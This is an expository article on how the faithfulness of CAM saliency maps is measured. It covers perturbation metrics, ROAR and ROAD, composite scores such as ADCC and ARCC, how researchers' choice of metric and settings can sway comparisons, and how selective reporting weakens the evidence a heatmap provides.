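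Support devices show why a low overlap score is hard to interpret. The network detected them very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the overlap was only 0.163 and the map's hottest point fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill. But the map may also have been too coarse. When a 14-by-14 grid is stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 140 pixels across, so the map couldn't trace a thin tube even if the network used only the tube.

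### Keeping only the highlighted pixels

Perturbation metrics change the image according to the heatmap and record how the network's output responds. They do not need an outline of the object, and they match the definition of faithfulness more closely than metrics that do.

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced two such metrics along with their new CAM method. Both begin by multiplying the image by the heatmap, so a pixel with a value of 1 stays as it was, a pixel with 0.5 fades by half, and a pixel with 0 disappears. Let Yᵢ be the network's confidence in the class for the full image i, and Oᵢ its confidence for the masked image. Over N images,

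Average Drop = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ.

If the confidence falls from Yᵢ = 0.8 to Oᵢ = 0.6, the drop is 0.2/0.8 = 25%. (Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with Oᵢ as the denominator, which would give 33%.) A lower drop is better, because a good map should keep the evidence. Increase in Confidence, also called Average Increase, is the percentage of images for which Oᵢ is higher than Yᵢ, and higher is better.

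A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged. The confidence stays at 0.8 and the drop is a perfect 0%, although the map contains no information about the network. Its Increase in Confidence is also 0%, since nothing changes. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, overcame that obstacle by changing a single pixel. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. Removing the corner shifts the confidence very slightly, and the metric counts any rise, however small. These are their results for VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

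| Map | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence | Average heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9% | 20.1% | 26.3% |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 24.8% | 20.3% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 45.5% | 100% |

Real methods can also gain by covering more of the image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had about twice as much heat as Grad-CAM (44.0% against 22.2%) and a better (lower) Average Drop (12.8% against 33.0%). Some of that advantage probably comes from hiding less of the image. But area is not the only factor, since Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 with less heat.

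Score-CAM may have a different advantage because it computes its weights from masked images, so the method resembles the test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) similarly criticises metrics that remove pixels for favouring methods that replace missing pixels the same way the metric does.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out both metrics in 2026, citing a flaw that other researchers had identified in 2024. Both were still in use in 2025. For example, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses Increase in Confidence as one of its main measures, though it warns that such metrics can mislead.

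### Removing and restoring pixels in order

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two metrics in 2018 that use the heatmap only to rank the pixels. One of them, deletion, sets the pixels to a constant value in batches, starting with the hottest. The software records the class probability after each batch, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good because the probability should drop sharply once the pixels that support the class are gone.

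For example, if the probability starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, the area under the curve is 0.175. With a worse ranking, the probability might fall to 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which gives an area of 0.45.

Insertion instead starts with a blurred copy of the image and first restores the pixels that have the highest values in the map. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the insertion score as the average class score over the partly restored images, so a higher score is better.

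Insertion and deletion reward different textures in a saliency map, though they seem to measure the same thing. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a saliency map improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that the scores diverge because deletion rewards a map concentrated on the few pixels whose removal lowers the class score most, while insertion starts far from a normal image and rewards a spread-out map that also restores secondary evidence.

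Fake-CAM shows that the insertion metric can be badly misleading when used without deletion. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had a better insertion score than Grad-CAM, 35.7% against 19.6%, even though nearly all its pixels had the same value. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was worse, at 32.9% against 11.1%.

A good deletion score also doesn't mean that a map will help people understand the network. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 participants, who studied a network's predictions and then tried to predict its output for new images. Seeing Grad-CAM maps while studying raised participants' accuracy by about a third when the network used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. But across six methods and three tasks, the methods with the best deletion scores were not the most useful to participants. The relationship may even have been negative, though six methods provide only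 weak evidence of that. A map can also be faithful to the network but hard for people to use.

### Images unlike anything in training

All these metrics show the network images with missing or faded parts, which are unlike its training images. A change in the output may therefore come from the damage rather than the loss of evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of pixels on a plain background, which a network might classify as a balloon. They start insertion from a blurred image partly to avoid the sharp edges of such a patch.

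Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy can fall because altered images look unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there. Much of the first network's drop in accuracy must therefore have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

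*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, shows how this can affect a comparison of heatmaps. The study repeated the deletion test, in which lower scores are better, with four ways of removing a patch. Three painted over the patch, and the fourth, attention masking, excluded it from the vision transformer's calculations.

| Removal | Random map | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
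|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM look no better than a random map, but both are clearly better with attention masking. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the two conditions, while the random map's score changes a great deal. The "black" value lay outside the range of any test scan, so the network's confidence probably fell quickly wherever the patches were. A low deletion score therefore means little unless it is compared with a random map's score under the same conditions. The network was only 57% accurate on three classes, so the exact figures may not apply to more accurate networks.

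### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the hottest 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, then repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

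If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels probably contained information that the new networks could not find elsewhere. In the 2018 experiments, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better. The experiments did not include a CAM.

Retraining creates another problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one the heatmap explains. Suppose every tumour scan also contains a mark, and the original network uses only the mark. If ROAR removes the marks, which a faithful map highlights, the new network learns to recognise the tumours, whereas if it follows an unfaithful map and removes the tumours, the new network learns to recognise the marks. Accuracy stays high in both cases, so both maps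 score poorly and the scores don't show which is faithful. Removing more pixels would eventually remove both cues, but it would not show which one the original network had used.

The holes can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object and leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

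Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each hole with a blend of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, so that the hole is harder to see. They found that this made retraining unnecessary, which saves up to 99% of the computation. Domeniconi and colleagues use a version that compares two orders of removal:

ROAD = average over k of (confidence after removing the least important k − confidence after removing the most important k),

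where k is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. If removing the coolest 20% leaves a confidence of 0.9 and removing the hottest 20% leaves 0.3, the difference at that step is 0.6. A map that carries no information should score close to zero, because both orders do about the same damage.

### Better scores from blurring

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR and ROAD reward a property unrelated to the network. They first compared two maps that ignore the network, one that removes random pixels and one that removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On bird photographs with half the area removed, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when random pixels were removed but only 28.2% when a rectangle was removed, because a network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a bird's head that is completely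 missing. Since lower accuracy counts as better, ROAR scores the rectangle much better than the random pixels.

Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps and repeated the tests on three datasets. In the 2026 version of the paper, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Before any blurring, the maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. They also retrained the networks in the ROAD test, which is usually run without retraining, so the ROAD result may not fully carry over to the usual version.

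They also proved that a map with no information about the model can score better than one that has it. Their example is an image of two pixels in which the first pixel alone determines the label. One map shows which of the two pixels the model relies on, and another always points to the first. The second map gets the better ROAR score because removing the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the label, which matches what the network uses only if the network found the same information.

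The experiments are less conclusive for CAMs. Grad-CAM maps are already coarse, so extra blurring changed them little and had no consistent effect on the results. The bias could favour CAMs over methods that score single pixels, but Song and colleagues did not show that it distorts comparisons between CAMs.

### Combining several metrics

Poppi and colleagues responded to Fake-CAM with a composite score called ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average heat in the map, and lower is better. For Coherency, the user masks the image with its own heatmap, makes a second heatmap from the result, and correlates the two. A high correlation is good. All three lie between 0 and 1, and ADCC is their harmonic mean after reversing the two for which lower is better:

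ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)).

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its terms is close to zero. One term is 1 − Complexity, and Fake-CAM has a Complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero. Fake-CAM ignores the image and produces the same map every time, which gives it perfect Coherency. Only the Complexity term prevents it from getting the best ADCC.

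In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues avoided that penalty with "HalfCAM", a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It fades the photograph by half, which many networks can tolerate. If we assume an Average Drop of 10%, a Complexity of 0.5 and a Coherency of 1, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73. For comparison, Poppi and colleagues reported 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 for Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet-18.

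Domeniconi and colleagues tested three trivial maps (HalfCAM, a Fake-CAM-like map and a map of random values) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real CAM methods, but all three maps scored low on ROAD.

Their own composite, ARCC, replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD).

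If HalfCAM's ROAD score were 0.02, its ARCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06. The paper favors ARCC over ROAD alone because ROAD considers only the order of the pixels. In one of its examples, raising every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth turned a value of 0.1 into 0.75 and made most of the map look hot. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

But ARCC can also penalise a faithful map. If a network relies on a background that fills 80% of the photograph, a faithful map has a Complexity of 0.8. Even with perfect Coherency and ROAD, its ARCC is only 3/(1 + 5 + 1) = 0.43. A faithful map of evidence that fills 10% of the photograph could reach 0.96. The Complexity term rewards compact maps, much as box overlap rewards maps that match the outline. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warned that Complexity and Coherency have drawbacks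 which ADCC inherits, and ARCC keeps both terms. *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025), a medical imaging paper, still described ADCC together with computation time as a reliable overall measure.

### Checking the metrics against known answers

A metric that exposes trivial maps may still rank real maps incorrectly. To test the rankings, Domeniconi and colleagues needed images in which they knew where the evidence for the class was, so they built a dataset of filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. They gave the shapes random colours, sizes, angles and positions, and placed them on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mixture of backgrounds, so the background could not help a network identify the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, which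 suggests that they relied on the shapes.

The researchers then applied five CAM methods and five other saliency methods to four networks. They compared each heatmap with the true position of the shape using cosine similarity, which is highest when two maps have the same pattern of heat. They then correlated each metric's scores with this similarity. The correlation was highest for ARCC and lowest for Average Drop.

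They repeated the analysis on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from separate parts. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing and see how the network's output changes, so the reference score for this dataset depends partly on what the network used. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds, and Average Drop again came last. Average Drop's weakness is the best-supported result, because it appeared on both datasets and agrees with the trivial-map tests.

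The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. The shapes are compact and often very small, which gives ARCC an advantage because it rewards compact maps. That advantage disappeared on FunnyBirds. On photographs where the network uses a wide area, the Complexity term could make ARCC less accurate than ROAD.

The "known answer" for the shapes is also not entirely certain. The design rules out the background as a clue to the class, but it does not prove that a network used the whole shape. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, just as the network in the earlier example recognised a cat by its ears. Filling in an empty circle would change its class, so the space inside is also evidence, and a reference map that marked only the line would omit it.

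Domeniconi and colleagues made the CAMs at the end of each network's shallowest stage, where the grid is fine enough for small shapes, rather than at the last layer, which most people use. Metrics that rank those maps accurately may be less accurate on the smooth 7-by-7 maps of a last layer. The researchers acknowledge that the images lack the variety of natural scenes, and plan to add more kinds of object and partly hidden objects.

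The most important difference from real images is that the dataset has no shortcuts. The true evidence always lies on the object that a person would outline, so a plausible map and a faithful one are nearly the same. The results therefore give some reason to trust ROAD and ARCC when a network uses the object, but they do not show whether either metric would score a map of the mark higher than a map of the tumour.

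## Choosing the metric and its settings after seeing the scores

Suppose the researcher with the tumour scans uses a metric, instead of judging by eye, to choose between a heatmap that highlights the tumour and one that highlights the mark. The deletion metric gives the better score to the map of the mark. The researcher then learns that deletion feeds the network images unlike its training data, switches to insertion, finds that the map of the tumour now scores better, and reports the insertion score. Nothing in the paper is false, but metrics, like CAM methods, all have known faults that a researcher can cite to justify dropping an unwelcome result.

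Some new CAM methods, including Grad-CAM++ and RefineCAM, came with new metrics. This can be innocent, since people who develop a method tend to notice what existing metrics miss, but a reader cannot tell whether the researchers chose the metric before or after seeing which method scored best on it. Poppi and colleagues complained in 2021 that most comparisons of CAM methods covered few networks and relied on visual inspection or on metrics that sometimes fail to convey the maps' quality.

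### Tuning a heatmap by its score

The pytorch-grad-cam library contains metrics as well as CAM methods, and its PyPI page says that one aim is to serve "as a benchmark of algorithms and metrics". The library's tutorial on metrics and tuning uses a single combined score to compare several methods, layers and target classes on one image, and calls a smoother map the "clear winner". Random maps, used as a baseline, do not always score much worse.

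This is a reasonable way to learn the software, and the random maps are a useful safeguard, but it is a poor way to choose a heatmap for a paper. The user picks the map with the best score on the same image it is meant to explain, so there is no separate check on the choice. If a random map can score nearly as well as the real ones, small differences between the real maps' scores are weak evidence that one map is better. The smoother map's better score is also hard to interpret, because blurring alone can improve a map's score, as Song and colleagues found with ROAD.

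The tutorial also points out that papers compute the "same" metric in different ways, and advises readers to be suspicious. The two printed formulas for Average Drop are an example. The advice is sound, but a user who has already seen the scores will find it easiest to be suspicious of the ones they dislike.

### How far accepted settings can move a result

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how much someone could change a comparison by using only settings that other researchers would accept. They write an evaluation as

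s = F(f, x, e, a, b, c),

where f is the network, x the image, e the heatmap and s the score. The letters a, b and c stand for the metric's settings, which the user has to pick. Without a known right answer, nobody can prove that one value of a is correct, but the literature suggests a set of acceptable values, A*.

They define two ways to exploit this freedom. "Intra-manipulation" picks the value in A* that gives one method its best score. "Inter-manipulation" picks the value that most favours one method m over its rivals, by maximising

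F(f, x, eₘ, a, b, c) − Σⱼ F(f, x, eⱼ, a, b, c),

where the sum runs over the rival methods j. The signs reverse for a metric on which lower scores are better.

Their experiments used a form of the deletion test, so lower was better. They varied three settings:

- **Step size.** The software removed 14, 28 or 56 pixels at a time from small images, and 112, 224 or 448 from ImageNet photographs.
- **Fill-in.** It replaced the removed pixels with one of two kinds of random noise or with a blurred copy of the image.
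- **Normalisation.** It either rescaled the heatmap's values first or left them alone.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, all based on common choices in published work. The fill-in has no obvious default. Black may suit ordinary photographs, but painting black over the black background of a handwritten digit changes nothing.

The three explanation methods were not CAMs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, plain gradients (which the paper calls "Saliency") measure the effect of small changes to each pixel, and KernelSHAP hides regions of the image. On 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, changing only the fill-in gave these scores:

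| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP is the worst method with noise and the best with blur, although the network, images and heatmaps are the same in both columns. A paper could report either column without breaking any convention.

On 500 small chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make each of the three methods win:

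| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because they appear to be totals over all the removal steps. A 28-by-28 image takes 56 steps at 14 pixels each but only 14 steps at 56 pixels each. This would explain why LRP's score gets worse in the row that favours it. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP differ by at most 0.4 in the last two rows, which may not be a real difference, but LRP's fall from first place to a clear last is more convincing.

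The change of unit also inflates the results for single methods. Intra-manipulation lowered LRP's score on the digits about threefold, from 25.20 to 7.86. If the starting settings took 28 steps and the best ones took 14, the average class probability fell by less, from 0.90 to 0.56, though that is still a large change.

The effect looked weaker on 100 ImageNet photographs, where plain gradients came first in every comparison printed in the paper. But the settings still changed the size of the lead, so someone choosing them after seeing the scores could report either a clear lead or a near tie. With one choice, plain gradients scored 147.56 and the next method 167.14, a gap of 12%. With another, the scores were 74.21 and 74.66, a gap of 0.6%.

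Wickstrøm and colleagues describe this as an attack on the evaluation by someone who deliberately searches the settings. A researcher can do part of the same search without intending to, by changing the fill-in only when a favoured method scores badly. The experiment shows how much such choices can affect the results, but not how often researchers make them this way.

### Averaging over the settings

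As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which uses every acceptable setting instead of one. For each setting, the user ranks the M methods from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. A method's Mean Resilience Rank is

r = (1/|A*|) Σ R(a)/M,

where R(a) is its rank under setting a, |A*| is the number of acceptable settings, and the sum runs over all of them. When low scores are good, a low r is good. With three methods and 18 settings, a method that came first 12 times and last six times would get (12 × 0 + 6 × 2/3)/18 = 0.22.

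Across the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is only weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Plain gradients won every printed comparison on ImageNet, but their mean rank there was the worst of the three, at 0.41. With three methods, a mean that high is possible only if another method beat plain gradients under most of the settings. If both sets of figures are right, someone could have chosen settings that made another method win on ImageNet. The search may have missed those settings because it maximised a difference between scores rather than looking for cases where another method ranked first. The ranking on ImageNet may therefore be less stable than the manipulation experiment suggests.

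The Mean Resilience Rank makes it harder to benefit from one lucky setting, but it requires much more computation. Eighteen settings require 18 evaluations of every method, and varying another parameter multiplies that number. Researchers also have to decide which settings are acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues concede that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. The ranks depend on which other methods are in the comparison, so they cannot be compared between tasks, and they don't show how far apart the methods' scores are.

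Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the settings share. All 18 versions are deletion tests, so any texture bias in deletion remains in the average.

### When the metrics disagree

A researcher can also change the metric itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used a method from psychology to test whether metrics are reliable. They checked whether each metric ranked the explanation methods consistently across images. A metric must be consistent to measure faithfulness well, but a consistent metric may still measure something else.

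The study used 10,000 test images and one network, which sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. It compared four explanation methods, none of them a CAM, with an edge detector that ignores the network. One metric removed pixels in order of importance, starting with either the most or the least important. Another removed pixels one at a time and correlated the change in the network's output with the map's values.

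The metrics ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the highest value for any version of any metric was 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Some of the inconsistency may be real, since one method could be better for some images and worse for others. Either way, a method's average score is a weak guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular image.

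The order of removal reversed the ranking of the methods. SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values did best when the hottest pixels were removed first. Removing the coolest pixels first put those two last and the edge detector among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this order rewards edge-like maps because they give low importance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over these areas removes little information. A researcher who reported only this order could conclude that an edge detector explains the network better than SHAP does.

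Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an example of how metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues introduced MetaQuantus, a framework that tests whether a metric's scores stay steady under small disturbances and change under disruptive ones. According to *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), they used a method similar to Tomsett's and covered ten measures. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite the MetaQuantus paper as earlier evidence that a metric's settings affect its results. Passing such tests would be reassuring, but a metric that consistently gave smooth maps higher scores might also pass.

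In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine methods, five of them CAMs, including Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. They also included three dummy maps: random values, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 smaller photographs with a third.

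Six of the metrics were supposed to measure faithfulness, but no two agreed significantly on all the networks and datasets, and none consistently ranked all three dummy maps poorly. Pixel Flipping, another name for deletion, ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. One metric ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. A high rank for the blob is weaker evidence against a metric than a high rank for the random map, because the main object in a photograph is often near the centre and the network may well use that object.

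Stassin and colleagues then repeated the faithfulness tests with four fill-ins: black, white and two kinds of random values. They compared the resulting rankings of the 12 maps using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, τ stayed above 0.85 whatever the fill-in, but for Pixel Flipping and one other metric it sometimes fell below 0.2. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, and a τ of 0.2 means that two fill-ins rank about 26 of those pairs in opposite orders.

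This is more direct evidence about CAMs than the manipulation experiment. It also fits the 2026 breast MRI study, in which whether CAMs looked better than a random map depended on the patch-removal method.

### Twenty metrics at once

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues published in 2024 in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 7,560 combinations of 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics, and several networks and datasets. The data include photographs, medical scans, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity.

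Three of the methods are CAMs. The table gives their ranks among all 17 methods on images, where 1 is best. IROF removes whole segments of an image instead of single pixels, and Sufficiency checks whether images with similar explanations get the same prediction.

| Faithfulness metric | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Insertion | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| ROAD | 4 | 5 | 3 |
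| IROF | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Average over all 11 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 |

Among the three CAM methods, Grad-CAM scores best on deletion, Grad-CAM++ on Sufficiency and Score-CAM on the other three metrics. How CAMs rank against other methods also depends on the metric. All three are in the top five on ROAD and IROF but in the bottom six on deletion. Researchers could therefore cite ROAD to promote a new CAM method, or deletion to promote a rival to CAMs.

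Klein and colleagues call this risk metric selection bias. They tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. Ranks from the 11 faithfulness metrics varied less than random for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in 56% of the combinations of network and image dataset, but for Score-CAM in only 11%. The metrics disagreed about equally often across networks and datasets, so a researcher cannot avoid the problem by choosing a particular network.

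Strong agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, and CAMs scored as more complex than most other methods, even though Klein and colleagues thought CAMs looked more compact and less noisy. All three metrics treat each pixel separately and give better scores to maps with few hot pixels, regardless of whether those pixels form one region or are scattered.

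Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. This is better than reporting one metric, but the average still depends on which metrics are included. They chose standard metrics from widely used software, and several of the 11 faithfulness metrics are variations on removing pixels in order. Including fewer of these might change the average rank of CAMs.

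Even in LATEC, Klein and colleagues "qualitatively tuned" the explanation methods' settings by eye for each dataset before they calculated any scores. They did this to avoid tuning the methods on the metrics, which is a good reason, and they found that the results for the top five methods held up under other reasonable settings. But the maps in the benchmark had already passed a visual check, so they were not free of human expectations.

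In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey similarly advised researchers to use several different metrics, treat none as authoritative and report where they disagree. The reporting matters as much as the number of metrics, because a researcher who calculates 11 scores and publishes the best three has more room to select favorable results than one who calculates only three.

### Progress that disappeared under equal tuning

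Research on using CAMs to locate objects shows how such choices can mislead a whole field. In weakly supervised object localisation, a network learns only from image labels such as "duck" but must draw a box around the duck. The 2016 CAM method tends to highlight only the most distinctive part, such as the head. Five later methods changed the training so that the map would cover the whole animal, for example by hiding random parts of the training images.

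Published results suggested steady progress between 2016 and 2019, with the best score rising from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of birds. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, then compared the original CAM with all five later methods under the same conditions. They used three networks and three datasets, tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, and chose the best combination using the same small set of images with known object positions, kept separate from the test images. The whole search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

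On a revised version of their metric, the five later methods averaged between 59.2 and 60.9, below CAM's 61.2. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, repeated the comparison with further changes to the metric and to how the maps were rescaled.

| Version of the comparison | CAM (2016) | Five later methods |
|---|---|---|
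| Original metric, best checkpoint | 63.8 | 62.7 to 64.0 |
| Revised metric, last checkpoint | 61.2 | 59.2 to 60.9 |
| Extended paper | 64.5 | 60.8 to 64.0 |
| Extended paper, different rescaling | 65.7 | 60.3 to 65.9 |

CAM comes first in some versions and just behind the leader in others, so "CAM is still the best" would be too strong. No later method leads it by more than 0.2 points in any version. Choe and colleagues changed their metric after the conference had accepted the paper, which could look like the problem they describe, but they published the results under both metrics and the main conclusion did not change.

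The threshold that turns a heatmap into a box was one of several things that had created the appearance of progress. In an invented example, an object fills four cells. CAM gives them values of 1, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and gives the background 0.05. At the usual threshold of 0.2, the box covers only one cell and fails. A method that spreads the heat might give the object 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and the background 0.1, so its box covers all four cells at the same threshold. CAM's box would also have covered all four at a threshold of 0.1. Choe and colleagues found the same pattern in real maps. The best threshold differed widely between networks and datasets, but the methods' results were similar when each used its best threshold.

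Another cause was hidden tuning, in which researchers used object positions to choose settings even though the task forbids training on them. One paper picked its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", and three compared settings on the test images. This tuning helps a method with more settings more than it helps CAM, which has few.

The old metric also counted an image as a success only if both the class and the box were right. In the extended comparison, two of the later methods classified images 2.8 and 2.3 points more accurately than CAM's networks did, which the old metric would have counted as better localisation. Finally, the papers tested their methods on different combinations of network and dataset and trained for different lengths of time, so few of their results were directly comparable.

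Choe and colleagues also trained a simple network directly on the object positions used for tuning, which came from a few labelled images per class. It averaged 71.9, compared with CAM's 61.2. This was a larger improvement over CAM than any of the later methods had made.

These results are about finding objects, not faithfulness, and the two aims can conflict. Choe and colleagues proved that if a background feature such as water is stronger evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are, no threshold on a faithful map of that evidence can separate the duck from the water.

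The comparison covers only methods published up to 2019, so it does not show whether newer ones improve on CAM. But its main safeguard, choosing the settings on separate images, is still useful, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used it for SVD-Fusion CAM in 2026.

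## How selection weakens the evidence

Choe and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate images because a result picked for looking good is weaker evidence than the same result from a choice made in advance. A short calculation shows how much weaker it can be for heatmaps.

### The best of ten maps

As an invented example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network uses the object in its images. A CAM method highlights the object with probability 0.8 if the network uses the object and 0.2 if it does not. The researcher fixes the method and settings in advance and makes one map, which highlights the object. This result is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if the network uses the object as it is if the network does not, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the researcher should now think there is an 80% chance that the network uses the object.

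Suppose the researcher makes ten maps, each with a different method, and publishes the best-looking one. Assume for now that the maps hit or miss the object independently. If the network uses the object, at least one map will almost certainly land on it. If the network does not, the probability that at least one map lands on it is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. The odds that the network uses the object rise by a factor of only 1.12, which moves the belief to 53%. The published figure looks the same as before, but the researcher would probably have had one like it either way.

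| Maps tried | At least one hit if the network uses the object | At least one hit if it does not | Belief after seeing a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 50% |

Much of the loss comes from the first few extra maps. Trying five maps instead of fixing one in advance cuts the 30-point gain by two-thirds.

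*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same arithmetic to several teams testing the same claim. In one example, a gene variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being linked to schizophrenia. A positive result from a single study raises this to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run similar studies and one finds a link, the chance is only 1.5 in 10,000. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same title, objected that the paper's argument for the claim in its title was partly circular and that its model understated how much evidence studies provide. The best-of-ten figure does not depend on that claim, because it uses only the probability of at least one hit in ten attempts.

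The researcher with the X-rays instead stopped at the first map that highlighted the tumour. With the same invented probabilities, each hit multiplies the odds by 4 and each miss divides them by 4. A hit on the second attempt leaves the belief at 50%, because the earlier miss cancels it. If the first hit comes on the third attempt, the two misses outweigh it and the belief falls to 20%, so the full record is evidence against the claim that the published map seems to support.

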